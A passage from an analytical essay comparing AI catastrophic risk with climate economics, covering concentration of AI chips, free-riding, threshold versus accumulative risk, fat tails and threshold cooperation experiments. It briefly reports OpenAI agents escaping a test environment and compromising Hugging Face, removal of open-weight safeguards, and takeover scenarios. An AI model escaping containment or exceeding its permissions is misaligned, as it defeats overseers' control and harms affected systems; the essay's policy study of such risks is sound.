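The emission shares come from an EU database, as reported in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). The chip shares are Epoch AI's estimates from customs records, published in *Geopolitics of AI*. The model shares are based on the count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That count includes models notable for their citations or historical interest, so it overstates how many countries are near the frontier.

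The six largest emitters (China, the United States, India, the EU, Russia and Indonesia) produce 62% of emissions, but half the world's people live there, and billions of them decide how much to drive or heat their homes. By contrast, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total.

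The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. That is a little under 40% of the 16 million or so that were probably running worldwide.

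### Why small numbers could help

The term "privileged group" comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups supply public goods more readily than large ones. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to justify providing the good alone. In an intermediate group, no member does, but each notices whether the others contribute. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so members contribute only if someone forces or rewards them.

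If each country's losses from an AI catastrophe would be proportional to its economic output, the United States would receive 26% of the worldwide benefit of any precaution, and would pay for it alone if it cost less than that. If the cost were between 26% and 43% of the worldwide benefit, neither the United States nor China would pay alone, but both could gain by sharing the cost, because together they would receive 43% of the benefit.

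The United States can also do more alone about AI than about climate. Eliminating all its emissions would still leave 89% of the world's, whereas rules for chips on American soil would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit and still make everyone safer, but they warn that powers acting separately could also intensify the race.

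Bargaining is simpler with fewer parties. Two countries have one relationship to manage and five companies have ten, but two hundred countries have 19,900. Each party also matters more. If a country with 0.5% of world emissions abandoned a promised 20% cut, the total would rise by 0.1%, which is easy to miss when emissions rose by 0.9% in 2025. If either the United States or China abandoned an agreement on AI, little of it would remain. Each could therefore believe that the other would quit in response, which is hard to believe in a climate treaty with many members. The threat helps only if each can see what the other is doing.

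The stable two-country coalitions in Nordhaus's model look less discouraging for AI than for climate. If only two countries could build dangerous AI, a coalition of the two would include every country whose restraint was needed.

### Few sources, many victims

Even a perfect treaty between the United States and China would take into account only their own losses, not those of everyone else who could be harmed. The two countries would bear 43% of total losses if losses are proportional to output, and about 21% if they are proportional to population.

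As in Nordhaus's model, the world's effort without a treaty is the sum, across countries, of each country's share of the losses times its share of the problem. If we use chips as a rough measure of each country's share of the danger and assume that losses are proportional to output, the United States, with 72% of chips and 26% of output, contributes about 19 percentage points (72% × 26%). China, with 10% of chips and 17% of output, contributes about 2. For carbon, the calculation uses shares of emissions instead of chips.

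| | World effort on carbon | World effort on AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Losses follow output** | about 10% | about 20% |
| **Losses follow population** | about 8% | about 5% |

The concentration of AI chips reduces free-riding a good deal if countries' losses are proportional to their economic output. If every life counts equally, it makes free-riding slightly worse than it is for carbon, because most of the chips are in a country with only 4% of the world's people. If the harm fell on countries in proportion to their chips, the share borne by the country causing it would be above 50%. People who infer from the small number of developers that cooperation will be easy are in effect assuming something like this.

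A treaty between the United States and China would also be lopsided. Suppose both adopted the standard that suits their combined 43% share of losses, and that the cost of precautions rises as steeply as in Nordhaus's model. The United States would bear 88% of the cost because it has most of the chips. Its net gain from precautions would be 13% lower than if each country acted alone, while China's would be about 50% higher. The United States would do better to refuse unless China offered something in return.

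A weaker common standard, at 30% of the efficient effort, would leave both countries better off than acting alone. But the United States would choose 26% by itself, so the treaty would add little to American precautions and would mainly raise China's effort, from 17% to 30%. These figures depend on chips being a fair measure of danger. If China can build equally dangerous models with far fewer chips, the burden would be more even and a stricter treaty would be possible.

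### What a defector stands to gain

The gain from breaking a climate pledge is usually spread thinly across a country's people. American emissions rose by 131.5 million tons in 2025. If avoiding each ton would have cost $25, Americans saved about $3.3 billion, or roughly $10 each.

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By August it was above $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The owners of a company growing that fast have an obvious reason to resist a pause. They would lose less than the company's full revenue, though, because much of it pays for chips and a company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models.

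Share prices show what investors expect to gain. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. The stock market valued it at $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July, according to CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. The July valuation is about 600 times 2025 revenue, so nearly all of it depends on future growth, which strict limits on training could prevent.

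The contrast with fossil fuels is weaker for fossil fuel producers. Saudi Aramco made a profit of about $161 billion in 2022, more than double Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in August 2026. Households and factories share the gains from cheap energy, but oil profits go to owners who are just as identifiable as Anthropic's. AI differs in how fast the gains can grow and how much of them may depend on getting ahead of competitors.

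Economists who study cartels find that members are most tempted to cheat when a single large order comes up, because winning it can be worth more than years of cooperation. An AI company would face the same temptation if it expected one model to decide the race, but would have less to gain by cheating if it expected rivals to match any lead within months. Anthropic's growth suggests that even a short lead is valuable. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, even though some of their models are only months behind. However, they also have fewer chips, and many charge less.

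### Companies or governments?

Five companies could probably negotiate faster than two governments, but they would have less reason to protect everyone else, because a company's owners mostly consider their own losses, while a government may at least consider those of all its citizens. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, and it would not restrain a new company that had not signed it.

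Rival developers can also profit from one another's growth. Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from xAI, the maker of the Grok models, for up to $15 billion a year. In principle, a supplier like xAI could punish a reckless customer by cutting off its access to chips, but the supplier would lose the rent.

A government can bind every company on its territory, and this is easier when it has only a few to inspect. But Olson used the same theory to explain lobbying. Being few in number would help developers agree on safety, and it also helps them resist regulation together. Developers were divided in the 2026 elections, which limited this advantage.

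### How long will there be only a few?

Concentration may increase at the frontier. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years. China may struggle to keep up, since Huawei, its leading chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

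Capabilities spread quickly behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. For each open-weight release, it reports how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | Meta | 71 |
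| **DeepSeek-R1** | DeepSeek | 130 |
| **Kimi K3** | Moonshot | 95 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | Moonshot | 64 |
| **Amazon Ergo** | Amazon | 175 |

The list runs from 2024 to December 2026 and shows no clear trend. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only public models, so the true lag is longer if the leading developers have stronger private models.

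Other estimates differ, partly because they use different tests. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. In April, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Estimates of six to twelve months had reassured policymakers until Kimi K3 came out in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Public tests may understate the lag, because their questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

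For catastrophic risk, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag in average scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, despite being half a year behind, turned published Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

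Open release increases the number of people who can use a capability much faster than the number who can train the next model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but training its successor still takes many chips and a skilled team. An agreement on training could therefore stay small for years, while an agreement to prevent misuse might have only months before its members lost control of the capability. Governments could restrict later releases, though Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

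The lag also limits how long the leaders could pause alone. If they stopped and followers kept their pace, the best open-weight developer would catch up in about three months on Raschka's figures, or eight on CAISI's. But followers may depend on the leaders for ideas or for model outputs to train on, in which case a pause would slow them too.

As a test, researchers could time how long followers take to match a model that its developer has described but not released. The followers could not train on its answers, so they would have to rely on their own work or published research. If they still caught up in three to eight months, a pause among the leaders would soon need the followers' agreement as well. If it took them several years, a deal among the few companies now at the frontier could hold much longer. Researchers would also need to record how many chips the followers used, because a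 capability that once took a million chips and now takes ten thousand is within reach of many more companies and governments.

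## Does AI risk build up like emissions or depend on capability?

Counting chips measures each country's share of the danger only if every chip adds about the same risk. Much of climate economics relies on the fact that every ton of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming. But one very capable AI system might cause a catastrophe that ten thousand ordinary ones could not, in which case regulators would have no unit comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide for measuring risk.

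### Why a ton of carbon can have a price

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that warming depends on total emissions to date, and hardly on who emitted them or when. Eighty20's *Carbon Overload* reports an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, that every 1,000 billion tons adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

The relationship is nearly linear because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra ton in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions grow, oceans and land absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each ton stays in the air. In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, the absorbed share falls from 70% in the lowest-emissions scenario to 38% in the highest.

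The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2025, Carbon Brief (2026) reports. That total counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Carbon dioxide alone is roughly 40 billion tons a year, according to Health Policy Watch. Five more years at that rate would add 200 billion tons of carbon dioxide, which would cause about 0.09°C of warming by the IPCC's best estimate. UNEP estimates that every five years at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

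Damage may not follow the same straight line, since an extra tenth of a degree probably hurts more in a hotter world. But in any given year, a ton emitted in Texas does the same harm as a ton emitted in Gujarat, so Nordhaus could use one figure, $25, for both. Cuts still matter after the world passes its 1.5°C target. Fortune (2026) quotes the climate scientist Andrew Weaver, who said the target was not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided still meant less damage.

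With a common unit, governments can tax each ton according to the damage it does. They can also limit total emissions and divide the total into shares. From 2026, the world could emit 130 billion more tons of carbon dioxide, or about three years of current emissions, and stay under 1.5°C. Companies can then trade their shares. If one factory can cut a ton for $10 and another for $60, the second can pay the first $30 to cut in its place, which leaves both better off and total emissions unchanged.

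Partial participation helps too. Over the past decade, 63 countries lowered their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. The world total rose, but by 1.8 billion tons less than if the 63 countries had kept their emissions constant, assuming their cuts didn't push any production abroad.

### Why capability has no equivalent of the ton

In the usual account of catastrophic AI risk, most of the danger comes from systems past some level of capability. One reason is that dangerous projects have many steps. For example, a novice might need a model's help with ten steps to make a pandemic virus, and one mistake would ruin the attempt.

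| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.1% |
| **70%** | 3% |
| **90%** | 35% |
| **99%** | 90% |

A model whose success rate at each step rises from 50% to 70% is still nearly useless for this purpose, but a further rise to 90% makes it very dangerous.

Large numbers of weak models can still be harmful. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, a thousand independent attempts would have a 62% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and a terrorist group would struggle to try a thousand times without anyone noticing.

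Suppose one frontier model runs on a million chips and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A thousand weaker models run on 2,000 chips each, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. Together, the weaker models use two thirds of the chips but carry about 1% of the risk. A tax proportional to risk would have to be 200 times higher per chip for the frontier model. To set it, a regulator would need a separate risk estimate for each model, whereas a carbon tax can use one estimate of the damage per ton for every emitter.

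A limit may suit AI better than a tax. Weitzman showed in 1974 that when regulators don't know what compliance will cost, a tax works better if each extra unit does about the same harm, and a fixed limit works better if the harm from each extra unit rises steeply. One year's emissions hardly change the damage from the next ton, which favours a carbon tax. An AI company, however, could pay the tax and still train a model past the point where it puts everyone at risk.

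A limit on computing power would have to apply to each system, and companies could not be allowed to trade their allowances. Suppose four developers may each use 25 units of computing power for training, and the danger starts at 60. If one developer buys the allowances of two others, the total is still 100, but that developer can now train a dangerous system with 75. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for each model, with extra duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get more capability from the same computing power.

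Partial participation also reduces AI risk less reliably than it reduces emissions. Signatures from countries with only weak models would add almost nothing. If two developers each have a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 19%, and stopping one developer lowers it to 10%. But if the two models share a flaw, so that either both would fail or neither would, stopping one developer doesn't lower the risk at all.

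### Barrett's types of public good

Wulfsohn borrowed Barrett's scheme, which sorts public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort.

| Type | Barrett's example | World gets | If the laziest country adds 1 | If the keenest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregate effort** | Climate mitigation | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| **Weakest link** | Disease eradication | 2 | 3 | 2 |
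| **Single best effort** | Asteroid defence | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Barrett's category of mutual restraint doesn't depend on the sum of countries' efforts. Protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate-effort good, like climate mitigation, and countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that harm it, so treaties for aggregate-effort goods can succeed.

Wulfsohn's comparison of technical safety work with asteroid defence is reasonable for discovering a safety method, since the first team to find one could tell everyone. But deflecting an asteroid protects every country, while a safety method protects people only from models whose developers use it. Smallpox eradication similarly needed only one good vaccine, but it had to wait for the last country with cases, Somalia in 1977. If a safety method is expensive or makes a model less useful, some developer may leave it out, and safety then depends more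 on that developer than on the best research.

Wulfsohn also expected governments to make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problem if they led AI development and weren't racing. Jones's estimate that the United States could justify spending some $300 billion a year fits this reasoning, but no government spends close to that. The low spending doesn't refute Wulfsohn, because companies lead development and they are racing, though it does mean that the comparison with asteroids offers little reassurance in 2026.

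Wulfsohn applied mutual restraint only to sharing the benefits of superintelligence. Holding back dangerous systems also looks like mutual restraint, but how much one country's restraint achieves depends on how individual systems contribute to the total risk. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the least careful developer determines how safe the world is, as in a weakest-link problem. If each new frontier model adds a similar, independent risk, restraint adds up much as emission cuts do.

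Barrett's types also require different treaties. Aggregate effort requires rich countries to help poor ones pay, and weakest links require minimum standards that apply everywhere. Barrett says mutual restraint needs no cost sharing, but that seems wrong for AI, because a developer that holds back may give up billions of dollars and want compensation.

Wulfsohn hoped that a taboo might develop against superintelligence like the one against using nuclear weapons. But states could respect the nuclear taboo and still keep their weapons, and it arose after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had demonstrated the harm. A taboo against building superintelligence would have to develop without such a demonstration.

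### The case that AI harm accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

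The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give hackers a way in. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

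A thought experiment can't show how likely any of this is, and these risks only partly resemble emissions. As with carbon, many people each contribute a little. But nobody knows how to add the harm from a deepfake to the harm from a hacked refrigerator, and both harms depend on how fragile everything else has become. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need ways to set thresholds and calculate how small risks combine.

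Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that watch different sectors for mounting damage, as financial regulators do. Neither remedy resembles a carbon tax. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds that much of the effort to manage a gradual loss of control would come downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

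The free-riding model fits better with *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which depends mainly on wages, is about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work more cheaply, most of that money no longer goes to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without a sudden jump in capability or an AI that seeks power.

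A company that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings, while the loss of human influence falls on everyone. This is an externality, like pollution, and a company that keeps its staff loses business to those that don't. A government could respond by taxing AI work as it already taxes wages. The tax would be cruder than one on carbon, because it would charge the same for a chip that helps find a new drug as for one that replaces a clerk.

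A country acting alone could also do more about AI risk than about climate change, for example by sharing AI profits among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because people could stay rich and still lose their say over what the economy produces.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both gradual accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Such progress could produce a system capable of a sudden takeover long before people had gradually lost their influence, so the gradual danger would add to the sudden one.

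The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. They consider a takeover by a superintelligence speculative and worry more about harms such as inequality and concentrated power. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful models. For example, an email filter can stop a phishing message no matter which model wrote it.

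If they are right, the climate comparison is much less useful, because there is no shared catastrophe that countries could leave others to prevent. Governments can mostly regulate the remaining externalities at home. Their argument is more convincing about slow adoption than about what happens inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. But OpenAI then paused some of its work, which looks more like an industry correcting a mistake than the start of a takeover.

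### Observations that could tell the pictures apart

Researchers could compare how many serious incidents each model causes with how much people use it. If harm accumulates, incidents should roughly follow use, so a popular but mediocre model should cause more of them than a brilliant one that few people can access. If risk depends mostly on capability, a few of the strongest models should cause most of the worst incidents despite accounting for a small share of use. Developers complicate the comparison by guarding their strongest models most closely.

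Kasirzadeh's account also implies that societies will take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size, such as blackouts and market crashes. If recovery times hold steady while AI use grows, the account becomes less plausible.

One way to watch for gradual disempowerment is to track the shares of GDP that go to wages and consumer spending. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that both will fall and stay down even as the economy grows, unless governments redistribute the gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new work, much of it supervising AI. A fall in the wage share would not by itself show which view is right, because by some official measures the American share had already dropped several percentage points after 2000, well before AI could have been responsible. The evidence for gradual disempowerment would be stronger if governments that came to rely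 on AI profits for revenue also paid less attention to voters.

A record of little harm so far is weakest as evidence against the threshold view, which predicts little harm until some system crosses the threshold. Evaluators can look for the threshold beforehand by testing whether models can complete whole dangerous projects, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts, instead of scoring each step separately. In the ten-step example, an improvement from 70% to 90% on each step raises success on the whole project from 3% to 35%.

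## Tipping points, fat tails and irreversible harm

Climate change may have thresholds too. Past some level of warming, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could disintegrate or the Amazon rainforest could die, and later emission cuts might not bring them back. Economists have studied such catastrophes as well as gradual damage, so even people who think AI risk depends on a threshold may be able to learn from climate economics.

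### Thin tails and fat tails

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C but could not exclude values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions that agree about the more likely values, both giving a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

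| Warming of at least | Thin tail (normal) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| **3°C** | 50% | 50% |
| **4.5°C** | 15% | 15% |
| **6°C** | 2% | 6% |
| **8°C** | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| **10°C** | 0.00007% | 1.4% |

The normal distribution has a thin tail because its probabilities shrink faster and faster as warming increases. The Pareto distribution has a fat tail because each doubling of warming only cuts the probability to about an eighth. At 10°C, the fat-tailed probability is about 20,000 times the thin-tailed one. We can hardly tell from past observations which distribution is right, because the two differ mainly at levels of warming nobody has observed.

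### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that ignorance tends to make tails fat. Suppose a harm is normally distributed around zero, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a harm of 6 or more is about one in a billion in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so the overall chance is 1.1%. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 would give only 0.1%. With a limited number of observations, we can't completely rule out any standard deviation, however large, and averaging over all of them produces a fat tail. More data makes the tail less fat, but no finite amount makes it thin.

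The second step is the usual assumption in economics that money is worth more to people who have less of it. In the formula Weitzman uses, with a typical value for risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

The average value of an extra dollar in the future is the sum of its value in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability. The sum stays finite only if the probability eventually falls more than a hundredfold with each further tenfold drop in consumption. It does in a thin-tailed distribution, but in a fat-tailed one the probability might fall with the fourth power of the number of tenfold drops, so going from ten drops to eleven reduces it by only about a third. Each worse disaster then adds more to the sum than the last, so the sum has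 no limit, and neither does the expected loss, for the same reason.

Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It implies that people should give up almost everything they have to reduce the risk, but Weitzman doesn't take that literally. Consumption can't fall below some minimum that keeps people alive, so he sets a floor based on what people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. If they value civilization at 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. An extra dollar at the lower floor is worth 100 times as much as at the higher one. With a floor, cost-benefit analysis gives a finite answer, but that answer may depend mostly on the value placed on civilization, which nobody knows how to measure.

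Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes of this kind, but in 2009 he considered climate change more worrying than any of them.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem holds only under strong conditions. One is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10^20.

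Weitzman's theorem also requires a fat enough tail. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*^*k*, and an extra dollar at that level is worth *c*^−*α*. The expected value of the extra dollar is finite if *k* is greater than *α*. To estimate *k*, Nordhaus collected large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2 for all of these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Weitzman uses an *α* of 2, so neither tail is fat enough.

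This evidence is weaker for the worst disasters. The estimate of 2.4 has a margin of error of 0.75, so the true value could be below 2, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Countries that went through civil wars could also trade with and get help from the rest of the world, which would be impossible in a catastrophe that struck everyone at once.

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If a carbon tax changed neither the likelihood nor the severity of the worst outcomes, those outcomes would be no reason for or against the tax. Likewise, the possibility of extinction supports an AI safety rule only if the rule makes extinction less likely.

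Weitzman replied in 2011 that removing the infinity doesn't solve the problem, because the results still depend on how economists treat extreme outcomes. A standard model put the damage from 10°C of warming at only 19% of output. Spread over two centuries, that loss would reduce annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide comes from the upper range of climate sensitivity, even without fat tails or events with a probability of 1% or less.

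The dismal theorem may matter less for AI than it first appears, because many people who worry about AI don't think the chance of catastrophe is remote. Roussel and colleagues' 15% is as high as the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C in the table. Jones could justify large spending with a risk of only 1% and an ordinary value for a life. The theorem is mainly relevant to people who think the chance is tiny but can't estimate it.

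### Waiting for more information

If a government doesn't know how bad a harm will be, it might do better to wait and learn more. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that irreversibility can be a reason to wait if the cost of prevention can't be recovered, or a reason to hurry if the harm can't be undone.

Suppose a government can buy a filter that costs 10 units and would prevent pollution damage that is equally likely to be 24 units or nothing. Buying now gains 2 units on average (12 − 10). If the government can first find out how bad the damage is, it will buy only in the bad case and gain 7 units on average ((24 − 10) / 2). Waiting is worth 5 units more than buying now because the government can't get its money back if the filter turns out to be useless.

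Now suppose some of the damage becomes permanent while the government waits. If more than 10 of the 24 units become permanent, waiting gains less than 2 units on average and the government should buy the filter now.

Climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. A power company can't recover the cost of a wind farm if warming turns out to be mild. But if all emissions stopped, roughly 70% of the extra carbon dioxide in the air would remain after a century and 40% after a thousand years, by Weitzman's rule of thumb. Pindyck found that studies that left out catastrophes tended to recommend moving slowly, because countries could still cut more later. Studies that included them recommended stricter cuts if emissions made a catastrophe much more likely. If emissions didn't affect its likelihood, there was little reason to give up cheap energy in the meantime.

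With AI, much of the harm from a pause is also irreversible. A developer can restart training, but a patient who dies during a one-year pause won't benefit from a drug that AI discovers a year late. But nobody can recall published model weights either, and people who lost control of a superintelligence might never get it back. If losing control is a realistic possibility and people would learn more about it during a pause, the value of waiting is a reason to delay the most dangerous systems. The same reasoning doesn't justify delaying rules on those systems, because by the time governments knew the rules were necessary, it might be too late to adopt them.

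A country that pauses alone could also suffer irreversible harm if a rival then gained a permanent lead. A joint pause mostly removes that risk, so the question is again whether countries can cooperate to stay below a threshold.

### An experiment with a threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this by having 400 University of Magdeburg students play a game in groups of ten. They did not tell the students the game was about the climate.

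Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and the students received the money to buy them. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip anyone contributed. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding, and then all made their actual contributions at the same time.

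In some groups, the students knew both the threshold and the loss. In others, they knew only the possible range for one or both when they contributed, and a spinning wheel set the actual value afterward.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| **150** | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
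| **100 to 200** | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| **100 to 200** | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was 150, a student who expected the other nine to contribute 15 chips each could spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. Contributing was the best response if the others contributed, which makes this an assurance game. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement". Two groups missed the threshold, each because one member contributed far less than promised.

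When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduced the chance of the €15 loss by only one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the student who contributed it, or €0.20 with the usual €0.05 payment. The chip cost €1, which was more than the student got back but less than the €2 it was worth to the group, so this version is a prisoner's dilemma. Each student would have gone home with €30 if everyone had contributed 20 chips, and with €16 if nobody had contributed any.

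Students also kept their word less often. With a known threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and the average group promised about 158 chips and delivered 77. (A 2016 experiment examined pledges more closely.)

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The same calculation gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should break down. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by 1/*R*. That chip costs €1 and is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, so it is worth buying only if *R* is below about 15.8.

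Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students.

| Threshold (chips) | Result | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | No group avoided it | 55% |
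| **135 to 165** | No group avoided it | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | One group had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation mostly survived when the students knew the threshold to within about 3% and collapsed when they knew it to within about 7%. Scientists know climate thresholds far less precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million, which is 22% either side of the midpoint.

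But these percentages depend on how much the players could lose. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, a chip would have been worth its price even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. So when there is a threshold, a worse catastrophe makes cooperation easier, unlike in Nordhaus's model of climate coalitions. If losing control of AI would be far worse than a delay, developers might be able to cooperate despite much more uncertainty than the students could tolerate. Neither experiment tested this, since the largest possible loss was €20.

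### From students to AI developers

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that people may not know which capabilities are dangerous until someone has developed them.

Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the probability at 20% in 2023. In a survey that year, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at every task. Roussel and colleagues warn that the studies behind their own 15% figure involve "significant model uncertainty".

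These numbers don't show where the threshold is. Two researchers could both put the risk at 15% but disagree about when to stop, because one expects to lose control of next year's models and the other expects trouble only from systems decades away.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) applies the threshold experiments to AI and argues that developers will take too few precautions as long as they disagree about where unacceptable risks begin. It also states that cooperation collapses when people are uncertain about a threshold's "location or consequences", but in the 2012 experiment only uncertainty about location had that effect.

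That finding may not apply to the AI debate, however. The students knew that missing the threshold would cost them at least €10, whereas some AI researchers doubt there will be any catastrophe. A developer who thinks the loss will probably be zero has little reason to contribute, even if everyone agrees where the threshold is.

The experiments' reasoning about incentives is the part most likely to apply to AI. When the threshold is uncertain, one developer's restraint only slightly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so the developer may prefer to let others hold back. Companies and governments would face this incentive just as the students did. The exact percentages probably don't apply, because they depend on the prices and losses in the game. The ten students were also equals, whereas one AI developer may be far ahead of the rest.

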